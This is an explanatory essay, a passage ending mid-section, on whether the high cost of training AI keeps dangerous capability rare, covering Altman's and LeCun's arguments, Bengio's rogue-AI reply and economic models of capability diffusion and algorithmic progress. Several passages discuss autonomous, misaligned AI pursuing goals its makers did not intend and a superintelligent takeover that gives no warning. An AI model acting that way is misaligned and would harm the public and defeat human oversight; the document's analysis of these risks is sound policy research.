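# Whether high cost can keep AI capability from spreading, and what safe-by-design systems change

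## The claim that high cost will keep dangerous AI from being built

The most capable artificial intelligence systems are expensive to build, and only a handful of companies build them. Some people find this reassuring because, if a system capable of catastrophic harm must cost at least as much, few organisations will ever own one, and governments can monitor those few. A related hope is that a rich developer will pay to work out how to make a powerful system safe, and that this will solve the safety problem for everyone. Both hopes rest on a cost barrier, meaning that a system is too expensive for most actors to build and therefore stays rare.

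Critics answer that any AI ability gets cheaper after someone first achieves it, that software spreads easily, and that nothing obliges later builders to pay for safety. A government that expects high cost to limit who can build dangerous AI can concentrate on supervising a few companies. Otherwise, it has to prepare for many holders of the same ability, including some it doesn't know about.

### Training, running and copying a model

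A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers (the weights) and a fairly short program that calculates with them. To train it, the developer starts with random weights and feeds in text. The program predicts the next fragment of a word (a token), compares its prediction with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, using thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) in parallel for weeks or months. Engineers measure this work, called compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

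Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it. The weights no longer change, and the chips pass the user's text through them once for each token of the answer. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token of training text, and running takes two operations per weight per token of output. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. A 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. The compute for that one training run could produce six billion such answers. Newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer use far more tokens per task, but one user's bill is still tiny compared with the training budget.

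Princeton Engineering (2024) put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at a reported $100 million or more, and that of Llama-2, which Meta released openly the same year, at under $5 million. Llama-2 was the weaker model, so the difference does not show that prices fell. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, gives $5.576 million for training DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is roughly an eighteenth of the estimate for GPT-4. That figure covers only computing time and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated the company's total infrastructure investment at about $1.3 billion.

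Which of those two numbers applies depends on who is building the model. A company that has to discover the method faces the larger one, because it also pays for its failures. A latecomer with a published method and rented chips may pay closer to the smaller one, though it still needs people who can make the method work. Adapting a finished model is cheaper still. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a narrow purpose, can cost as little as $200, according to the same post.

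Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. The copy works as well as the original. Whoever has it still needs chips to run it (a couple of high-end GPUs at this size, many more for the largest models) but pays nothing towards the training.

The price of frontier AI capability differs from the price of a fixed capability. Frontier capability is the best performance any system has at a given moment, so the level it refers to changes over time and can stay expensive indefinitely. A fixed capability is one stated level of performance, such as doing a certain task reliably, and its price can fall. Digital cameras show both patterns. In 1999 a camera that took pictures of about three megapixels cost a professional photographer several thousand dollars. A cheap phone now does better,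 yet the best camera on sale is still expensive. If AI becomes dangerous at a particular level of performance, the price of that level determines who can reach it.

### The argument in two forms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asserted parts of the cost argument in 2023 without endorsing all of it. The first form of the argument is as follows.

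1. An AI system able to do catastrophic harm costs so much to train that only a few organisations can pay.
2. The price of that ability stays out of everyone else's reach.
3. Nobody gets hold of such a system without paying to train it.
4. The few organisations that can pay answer to governments, courts and the public.

If all four hold, dangerous systems stay few, and somebody answerable controls each of them. The second form adds a claim about design.

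5. Those organisations know how to make such a system safe, or will find out before they need to.
6. They choose the safe design even where it costs extra money, time or performance.
7. Nobody outside the group builds an unsafe system of comparable ability.

If these premises hold, no unsafe system of that power gets built. The last premise depends on the first form, since outsiders will remain without such a system only if the price stays high and existing copies don't spread. This dependence would be slightly weaker if a safe design were also the cheapest and most capable, because outsiders with ordinary motives would adopt it on their own.

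The claim starts from a remark Sam Altman made to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies*, published by GeekWire, reports him saying that few companies would be able to train "the true frontier models", "just because of the resources required". He concluded that OpenAI and its competitors needed close oversight, which is a much more modest claim than that cost will keep the public safe. His remark was also about frontier models, so it could stay true for decades while the abilities GPT-4 had in 2023 became cheap.

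LeCun applied the cost argument to criminals and terrorists. He told WIRED in December 2023 that they would need money, talent and "2,000 GPUs somewhere that nobody can detect", a remark Business Insider reported in *Meta's chief AI scientist says terrorists and rogue states aren't going to…* (2023). Money is the smallest of these obstacles. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, 2,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $8.6 million. Staying hidden is harder because cloud companies know their large customers, and recruiting staff is harder too. But LeCun was defending the open release of models, and a person who downloads a released model avoids most of the training cost.

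LeCun also gave the plainest statements of the second form. At a Meta event in Paris, he said people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems that nobody has tested thoroughly (Kahn, 2023, *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*). He told the BBC, in a remark repeated by TechSpot, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." He was optimistic partly for technical reasons. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he proposed hard-wiring objectives into a system so that "by construction" it cannot produce an output that breaks them, and compared the task to making jet airliners reliable. He later made the same comparison, according to Digital Watch's session summary *Steering the future of AI*.

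The airliner comparison supports the claim that engineers can make a frightening technology safe, but it supports less well the idea that they do so before anyone gets hurt. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind aviation safety.

In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun told the journalist Billy Perrigo that if somebody builds a bad system anyway, smarter, well-behaved AI would defeat it, much as police and armies deal with violent people. Perrigo objected that police and armies hold a monopoly on force, which nobody would hold in a world of openly released AI. LeCun's fallback argument works even if unsafe systems exist, provided that the safe ones are stronger and already in place when an attack comes.

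### Bengio's reply

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, objected that being able to build AI safely does not mean nobody will build it unsafely. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published in May 2023, he wrote that even if researchers knew how to build safe superintelligent systems, "it is not clear how to prevent" people from also building potentially rogue ones, which he defined as autonomous systems that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. In an interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour the same year, he granted that scientists in the laboratories might choose the safe design but said that somebody elsewhere with enough compute might not.

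The reply to this claim is that prices fall, models can be copied and shared, and developers who skip safety measures avoid their cost. Bengio expected cheaper hardware and openly shared software to put a capable model within reach of "any hacker", who could then give it their own instructions. He contrasted this with the nuclear bomb, which requires enormous capital and expertise and destroys a city or a region. The leaders could still keep their lead, since falling prices also let the largest spenders buy more performance with the same budget.

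A month later he turned the dispute into a poll. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) asks readers to put a probability on four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to its rules:

- A: within ten years, researchers will have found a way to make superhuman AI for a sum "affordable to a midsize company". Superhuman here means better than people at a very wide range of tasks.
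- B: given A, somebody will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, so that it pursues goals its makers did not want.
- D: even then, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

Bengio poses Statement A as a question for respondents, not as a measured forecast. He approximates the overall risk as a × [1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)] × (1 − d), where a, b, c and d are the four probabilities. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the two routes to a dangerous system occurs, whether deliberate or accidental. Answers of 50%, 20%, 50% and 50% give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%. Someone who believes in the cost barrier would give a low value for a, while LeCun's fallback amounts to a high value for d.

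The formula treats the two routes as independent, which is not quite right, because both become more likely as more people hold the system. Bengio himself remarked that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would cut the overall probability by almost as much. Suppose each holder independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster (an invented number). With n holders, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 0.1% for ten holders and about 63% for ten thousand. On those assumptions, a barrier that keeps the number of holders at ten greatly reduces the risk, even if each holder is still as likely to cause a disaster.

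### The careless builder, the malicious builder and the user of an old copy

For the cost argument to succeed it has to cover three people, and they respond to different obstacles.

Careless builders have money and no wish to hurt anyone, and they may not recognise the danger at all. Bengio's examples are companies fighting for market share and military organisations that want AI agents for a cyberwar. Either may find that a more autonomous system performs better. LeCun's line about simply not building unsafe systems appears almost word for word in the FAQ. Bengio answered it by citing the Trinity test of 1945, when scientists exploded the first atomic bomb despite uncertainty about whether it might ignite the atmosphere. A cheap and well-publicised safe design would help with careless builders, and so would a law, because authorities can generally find them.

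Better safe-by-design systems will not deter people who want to build AI to cause harm, because they would reject a safe system at any price. Only a lack of money, hardware or skill, or the risk of discovery, stands in their way, so stopping them depends on whether those obstacles last.

People can use an existing model without paying to train it, and some of them may be careless or malicious. They can download a released model, receive a stolen one, or keep an earlier version after its developer has improved the design. Hinton, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, called releasing the weights of large models "crazy" because a malicious person can fine-tune them. Even a model that was harmless as built can become part of another system. Bengio's example is Auto-GPT, which took ChatGPT, a model with little capacity to pursue goals, and ran it in a loop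 that set sub-goals and worked towards them. He concluded that a recipe for safe and useful AI "is not sufficient" without a political and social environment in which people follow it.

### Which evidence bears on which premise

Determining whether a dangerous ability will stay too expensive to build requires measuring how much compute and money it takes to reach a fixed level of performance from year to year. Figures for the newest model do not show this, and neither do running costs alone. According to a submission published by the US Senate Commerce Committee, the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls by about 90% every twelve months. This indicates how much someone who already has a copy of a model might save, but not how much a new builder would have to spend.

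We can test the premise that nobody gets a system without paying to train it without tracking prices over time, because even one leak counts against it, whatever the training cost. Kahn noted that Meta had restricted its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, but that the full weights soon appeared online. Open releases, thefts and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) also bear on the premise.

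Whether the few big spenders are accountable depends on institutions, and the closest test is the record of earlier attempts to keep a technology scarce. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay in favour of open models, questions their accountability. It argues that if only groups with massive resources, or groups willing to steal, have the strongest systems, those groups could become more powerful than any state, and it is then unclear who would hold them to account.

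Whether developers can and will build safe systems depends on the engineering record of safe design and on how much more safe systems cost. If a defect turns up after release, a repair protects only the people who run the repaired version, so studies of software updating are also relevant.

Both the argument and the reply depend on the assumption that wide access to capable models would do serious harm. The Princeton Engineering piece reviewed the evidence after a workshop in late 2023 and found very little sign that openly released language models helped bad actors more than closed models or ordinary tools did. That finding covers the models of the time and may not hold for much stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates criminal hacking with open-weight models, a costly nuisance that society can respond to after it appears, from a takeover by a superintelligent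 system, which would avoid giving any warning. A cost barrier that lasts a year or two may give people enough time to prepare defences against hacking. To protect against a takeover, it would have to last until somebody had a defence that worked.

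## Economic models of how capability spreads as cost falls

How long a cost barrier lasts depends on how quickly the price of a fixed capability falls and how many people can afford it at each price. Several research groups have built simple economic models of this process. They assume that training gets cheaper and agree that a capability then spreads, but they differ on whether the biggest spenders keep a worthwhile lead as it spreads.

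### Cheaper training has two effects

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how a developer turns money into a trained model in two steps. First, an investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, where f_h is the price performance of the hardware. Training then turns those operations into performance, p = f_a(b), where f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a method needs less compute for the same result. "Compute efficiency" is the paper's term for the combined relationship between investment and performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) is a shorter version, published at the AAAI conference.

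As chips and methods improve, the investment needed for a given level of performance falls, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). The performance achievable with a given investment also rises (the performance effect). For instance, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A developer with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could pay for a much larger training run.

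The analysis then covers three groups over repeated improvements in efficiency. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI to their products, have substantial budgets but don't try to lead. Individuals, academics and small collaborations can afford little. Suppose an ability, "Capability X", appears once an AI model passes a certain level of performance, and at first nobody can afford that level. Each gain in efficiency raises the performance every group can afford, and the group with the biggest budget gets Capability X first. With further gains, the secondary actors get it and later the third group does, by which time the large investors have moved on to something new.

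This sequence depends on the simplifying assumptions that each group's budget stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and nobody uses a model that someone else trained. The last assumption fails whenever a developer releases a model's weights, a step that Pilz and colleagues call irreversible.

Large spenders will not discover every danger first. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3 the same year. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A government that watched only the largest training runs would miss such tools. A large developer can also overlook what its own model can do. Users may then discover the capability after release, and the developer loses the time it had to prepare.

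### A worked example

The paper's graphs are conceptual and have no measured slopes, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10 actors can spend $1 billion, 100 can spend $100 million, and so on, with the number of actors inversely proportional to the sum. Training a capability initially costs $1 billion, and the cost falls to a third of its previous level each year. After t years, it costs $1 billion ÷ 3ᵗ, and 10 × 3ᵗ actors can afford it.

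| Years | Cost of the capability | Actors able to afford it | Training that $1 billion buys, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 | $1 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | 90 | $9 billion |
| 4 | $12.3 million | 810 | $81 billion |
| 6 | $1.4 million | 7,290 | $729 billion |

After six years, the ten original actors are still far ahead because their unchanged budget buys 729 times as much effective training as it did at the start. But 7,280 other actors can now afford the capability that only those ten could reach initially.

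Most organisations that can afford the $1.4 million have no wish to train a dangerous system, and many lack the engineers. If only one in a hundred would train one, the count after six years is 73 organisations. That reduction delays every milestone by about 4.2 years, the time it takes for the cost to fall by a factor of 100 if it falls threefold each year, but it does not change the growth rate. The table also omits everyone who gets a copy of a model without training one, and their number could be much larger.

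### When keeping others out becomes too expensive

In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) considers both what actors want and what they can afford. An actor has a reason to acquire a capability when its value to that actor exceeds the cost of getting it, so more actors have a reason to acquire it as the cost falls.

The other half of the model is a governance regime, the controls that keep a capability from people the authorities do not trust. The authorities tolerate a certain amount of access. Falling costs widen the gap between that amount and demand, so the authorities have more people to watch and stop. If this becomes more work than they can sustain, the regime fails even though its rules have not been relaxed.

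Sytsma concludes that failure requires three conditions to hold at once and that policy can influence two of them. The parts of the model suggest a plausible set, although what follows is a reconstruction and not Sytsma's own list:

- The cost falls far enough for demand to exceed tolerated access.
- The burden of enforcement rises with the number of actors the regime has to exclude.
- That burden eventually exceeds the money, staff and political support available.

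On this reading, policy has the most influence over how enforcement works and what resources it gets. Policy can delay the fall in cost, but chips and methods keep improving elsewhere.

The invented example shows how much the method of enforcement matters. Suppose a regime accepts the ten original actors, spends $1 million a year monitoring each of the others who can afford the capability, and has an annual budget of $1 billion. Its annual cost is $80 million after two years and $800 million after four, and exceeds the budget within another three months. If the regime could instead monitor many actors together, at an annual cost of $10 million times the square root of their number, it would spend slightly more after two years, $89 million, but stay within budget until a little after year six. Sytsma recommends investing in this kind of enforcement, whose cost grows slowly as the number of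 actors rises.

Controls that raise the price of acquiring a capability, such as export controls or rules on cloud access, delay its spread less than the price increase might suggest. In the example, tripling the price delays it by one year, and raising the price tenfold delays it by about two. The controls also deter only actors for whom the capability is worth slightly more than it costs. An intelligence service that values the capability at a hundred times its price will still buy it if the price triples.

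Such a rule may even make matters worse. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between channels that the authorities can and cannot monitor. For example, if a rule makes a supervised service more expensive and its customers switch to a downloaded model, the authorities know less about them than before.

Sytsma would use the time gained to protect the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm, because those may remain scarce after the models have spread. Biological weapons are a good candidate for this approach. RAND (2026) proposed nine layers of defence against AI-enabled biological attacks, including wider screening of the materials an attacker would need and the customers who order them. Screening might stop a lone individual with few resources, but a well-funded group could work around it, so the plan also relies on detection and deterrence. RAND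 cautions that some of the measures will take years to build. Computer crime has fewer scarce inputs to protect, since an attacker may need little beyond a capable model and a network connection.

### Whether small budgets catch up

In the worked example, the leaders stay ahead indefinitely because more compute always brings a worthwhile improvement. Pilz and colleagues point out, however, that some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have brought little benefit since. Smaller developers catch up on such tasks because their performance still rises while the leaders' barely does.

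Other conditions favour the leaders. They have increased their spending faster than others, and they can keep better methods secret. Where only relative performance counts, a tiny lead may be enough, as when a trading algorithm gets the trade by being marginally faster than its rivals. A company that loses its technical lead can still dominate its market and protect its profits, for instance by building its model into products that customers find hard to leave. This dominance does not protect anyone else from a dangerous model.

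Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will erode the lead even without a hard ceiling. Their "meek" models are those that developers train or run on small budgets. The argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and uses an empirical formula for the lowest loss that a developer can reach with compute C:

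L = 1.7 + 1070 ÷ C^0.155

No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute closes about 30% of the remaining gap to that limit, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The authors compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one who starts at $1,000 but multiplies the budget by about 3.57 every year. Better hardware multiplies what both can do by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply it by 2.8. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 3.92 a year and the big spender's by about 14. If C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, the gap in loss after t years is:

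1070 ÷ (3.92ᵗ × C₀)^0.155 − 1070 ÷ (14ᵗ × C₀)^0.155

If a dollar buys 10¹⁷ operations, as the paper assumes, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. Replacing the exponent of 0.155 with an older estimate of 0.057 delays the peak to about ten years.

By year ten, the leader is spending about $340 million on a model. By year twenty, the formula puts its spending at more than $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output, so the far end of the curve is not a realistic forecast. In the paper's tests, slowing or stopping the growth in spending after five years changed the gap little, because by then extra spending gains the leader very little.

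The delay can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks. At these growth rates, the small developer needs about 1.93 years to make the progress that the leader makes in one. It matches the leader's year-five model in year 9.7 and the leader's year-ten model in year 19.3, so the delay grows from 4.7 to 9.3 years. Someone with $1 million would match the year-ten model in a little over four years. If the worry is a fixed dangerous capability, these delays matter to defenders, and they depend heavily on the budget of the person who might misuse it.

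Gundlach and colleagues called the evidence from actual models inconclusive. They compared the best model available for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price and found that scores were converging fast, but this comparison covers only the cost of running models. For training, they had to use the number of weights as a rough substitute for compute, and on that measure the gap looked constant or even growing. They were also unsure whether the argument holds for models that learn from synthetic data or by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), since such models can go beyond imitating a fixed body of human text.

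A year later, the same MIT group qualified the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that convergence depends on how one measures capability. Any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of exam questions a model gets right, must converge. A measure without a limit converges, under mild conditions, only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. With steady exponential growth, the logarithm of the leader's compute approaches a constant multiple of the logarithm of the small developer's compute, and taking a second logarithm turns that multiple into a constant gap. A measure that grows at least this fast leaves the leader with a permanent advantage.

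A cheap model can approach an expensive one in error rate while falling further behind in the length of task it can finish. Suppose the cheap model makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a task and the expensive one in 0.1%. If a single mistake ruins the task, the cheap model has an even chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and the expensive one a job of about 693. Some years later, the error rates are 0.1% and 0.001%. The difference between them has shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.1 percentage points, but the models now have an even chance of finishing jobs of about 693 and 69,300 steps. Users who want a short task done reliably will hardly notice the difference, but those who want to hand over a year-long project will pay for the expensive model.

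Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to dangerous capabilities. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. The harm then depends mainly on who can reach that threshold, and developers with fixed budgets eventually will. Similarly, a cheap phone can already beat any human at chess, even though better chess programs exist. Other dangers have no obvious threshold, because an attacker with a stronger model can hit more targets, move faster and adapt better to a defender. In those cases a well-funded attacker keeps an edge over a poorly funded one, though the poorly funded attacker still becomes more dangerous.

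### Why cheaper AI may raise spending

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, argued in its newsletter that greater efficiency would probably make AI companies spend more. Many commentators had expected companies to buy fewer chips after DeepSeek trained a strong model for comparatively little money. If the commentators were right, the leaders' budgets would stagnate and smaller developers would catch up sooner.

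Better methods raise the performance that a developer can expect from a very large training run, which makes such a run more attractive. Cheaper AI services can also replace other things that businesses pay for, above all human labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily buyers switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. A fall in the price of AI raises its share of total spending if the elasticity between AI and other goods is greater than one, and lowers it if the elasticity is less than one.

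Epoch AI's newsletter gives only qualified support to the popular comparison between AI and the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource such as coal more efficiently increases total consumption. Most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound in demand is too small for that, and better fuel economy in cars has mostly saved money. For AI, the newsletter instead cites the historical record, in which spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms rapidly became more efficient.

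That record disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It does not show how much of the increase efficiency caused, because investors were also responding to new products and to expectations of future profit. Spending on ordinary computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, AI could follow the same path if its uses become saturated, but this is less likely if AI can take over a large share of human work.

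Even if spending keeps rising, the price of an older capability still falls. Distillation does very little for the leaders and mostly helps others reach a level that already exists, whereas DeepSeek's changes to its model's design should also improve the largest training runs. The rebound argument is therefore a reason to expect the frontier to stay expensive, but not a reason to expect last year's frontier to stay out of reach.

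### Using stronger models to defend against weaker ones

LeCun's fallback, that good AI will defeat bad AI, depends on a lasting lead. Pilz and colleagues take the idea seriously, arguing that a leading developer could find flaws in widely used software before weaker models can exploit them. It could also detect attacks and disinformation automatically. Even if its model were no better than the attackers', the developer could run many more copies of it.

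The leading companies have started to offer help with cyber defence. According to Mint's *Futile to resist?*, an opinion column from September 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April alongside its Claude Mythos Preview model. The project gave partners such as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia a head start in securing their software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. OpenAI followed in May with a programme called Daybreak and later pledged $1 billion to widen access to its defensive tools, training and other support. Leading companies can therefore offer this help before a comparable model is widely available.

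How much protection this gives depends partly on the size of the lead. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but was not "uniquely good" at it. If that is right, defenders have less time than the publicity around the model implied. Stamos works for an AI security startup and was arguing against a government ban on the model, so he had reasons to play down how much it stood out. He did say it was especially strong at writing working exploits.

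Defenders also need access to AI models when they are attacked. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. A hospital that relied on one of these hosted models for its security would suddenly have lost access, while an attacker using downloaded weights would have been unaffected. Access is also uneven in ordinary times. In late August more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter calling on AI laboratories to give defenders greater access to advanced tools, funding and training. Mint raises the concern that small firms and public institutions with tight budgets will be left out.

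Some attacks are also easier to carry out than to stop. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a protein model, for which even a considerably better model may fail to find a cure. And a defence that works well against a few attackers can fail against many. Suppose it stops 999 attacks in 1,000, and every actor in the worked example who can afford the capability launches one attack a year. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.09 in year two and 7.3 in year six. If only one actor in a hundred attacks, both numbers are a hundred times smaller, but the expected number still triples every year. The defence would have to cut its failure rate by two-thirds every year to hold that number steady.

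The argument works best for software, where finding and fixing a flaw can block a whole class of attacks for those who install the fix. It works much less well for biology. It also does not help when the leader's own system is the danger, because no stronger model exists to defend against it.

### The rates and values that the models assume

We cannot use any of these models to predict when a particular dangerous capability will become affordable to a particular group, because the answer depends on assumed numbers. The worked example is just as sensitive to its assumptions. If the cost falls threefold each year, 7,290 actors can afford the capability after six years, compared with 640 if the cost halves each year and over 156,000 if it falls fivefold. The assumption about budgets matters as much. If the number of actors who can pay grows with the square root of the fall in cost, the threefold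 case gives 270 actors.

Sytsma's model requires both the cost of training and the value of a dangerous capability to the people who might misuse it. Researchers can measure the cost, but the value is much harder to observe. A criminal group may want a hacking tool only if it earns back its cost, while a group that wants to cause mass death may spend everything it has. How much access a regime should tolerate is also a matter of judgement. Society might tolerate a thousand people having a tool for fraud, but even one careless person with a tool for starting a pandemic could be too many.

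The smooth curves also depend on treating each actor's acquisition of a capability as a separate event. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of releasing a model's weights, lists this assumption among its limitations because it rules out common shocks and actors learning from one another's success. The paper suggests that later models treat leaks, theft, independent development and foreign releases as separate channels, each with its own risk. In the worked example the number of holders triples each year, but a leak in the first month could give the capability to thousands of people at once.

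## What it costs to reach the same capability, year by year

The worked example assumed that the cost of training a fixed capability falls threefold each year. The most cited estimate is close to that, but newer ones go up to sixtyfold, and in experiments with very small models the fall is less than twofold. Researchers got most of these figures by fitting trends to records of past models. Others come from cases where someone matched an older model and reported what it took.

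### Cheaper chips and better methods

Chips have improved fairly slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the amount of calculation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If nothing else changed, a $100 million training run would still cost about $7 million after ten years.

Algorithmic efficiency has improved much faster. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a fall of 2.8 times a year, which most people round to three. They collected 231 models that researchers had tested on the same few bodies of text, mainly Wikipedia articles, and compared how well each model predicted the next token. Their starting point was a scaling law,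 a formula that links a model's loss L to its number of weights N and the number of tokens D in its training text:

L = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The formula represents each year's improvements as if they multiplied N and D, so a 2023 model performs like a larger 2012 model trained on more text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective N and D add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If better methods doubled the effective size every 18 months and the effective amount of text every 15 months (invented figures), effective compute would double every 8.2 months.

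The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stages that turn the raw model into an assistant or teach it to reason through problems.

Text prediction is a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models and tests that connect them. The next step assumes that capability C depends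 on training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so comparing the sizes isolates the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

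That result depends almost entirely on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50.

Later the same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could restrain AI development, published a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how little training compute later models need to reach a level of capability that some model has already reached. It uses several levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. In the median line, the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average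 of the lines, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a factor of about 60.

### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. The 2024 study covers pre-training up to 2023. MIRI's study covers a later period, includes post-training, and allows for distillation, which the 2025 benchmark study tried to exclude. A company following the leader can use the leader's model to produce training data, and it knows from the start that the goal is achievable. MIRI calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from the rate at which better methods advance the frontier.

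The catch-up rate is the more relevant one for the cost barrier, because a latecomer can use every shortcut, including distillation from a stronger model. But it understates the total cost, because researchers who count the compute of a distilled model normally leave out the compute used to train the stronger one. A latecomer can reach the capability at the lower cost only if someone else has already paid to train the stronger model and the latecomer can use it.

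The method also produces very noisy numbers. Across MIRI's capability levels, the yearly fall ranges from 2 times to about 30,000 times, and several of the trend lines run through only two or three models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay, gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two points implies that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

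A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Many people believe that the developers of both models made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute, which would make later models look unusually efficient. The author reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average dropped from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew the claim that they drove the result.

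Benchmark scores also make later models look more capable for their compute than they are in use, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks that everybody reports and test questions leak into training data. Still, the critic predicted that within a year somebody would match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 with about a thirteenth of its training compute, and the author considered that quite likely too. MIRI's own overall estimate was that the compute needed for the same capability would fall by a factor of 20 in the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

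The lower estimates also have problems. The first author of the 2024 study wrote the Epoch AI essay and concedes in it that the study wrongly assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. The essay's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

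*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar figures: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a rate of about 3 times a year from a paper called *Price of Progress*. Their agreement can mislead, because the last figure comes from the price of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, and is weak evidence of what it costs to train them.

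### How long a latecomer has to wait

Suppose a capability costs C today and its cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C ÷ rᵗ. Setting this equal to a budget B and solving for the time gives:

T = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r)

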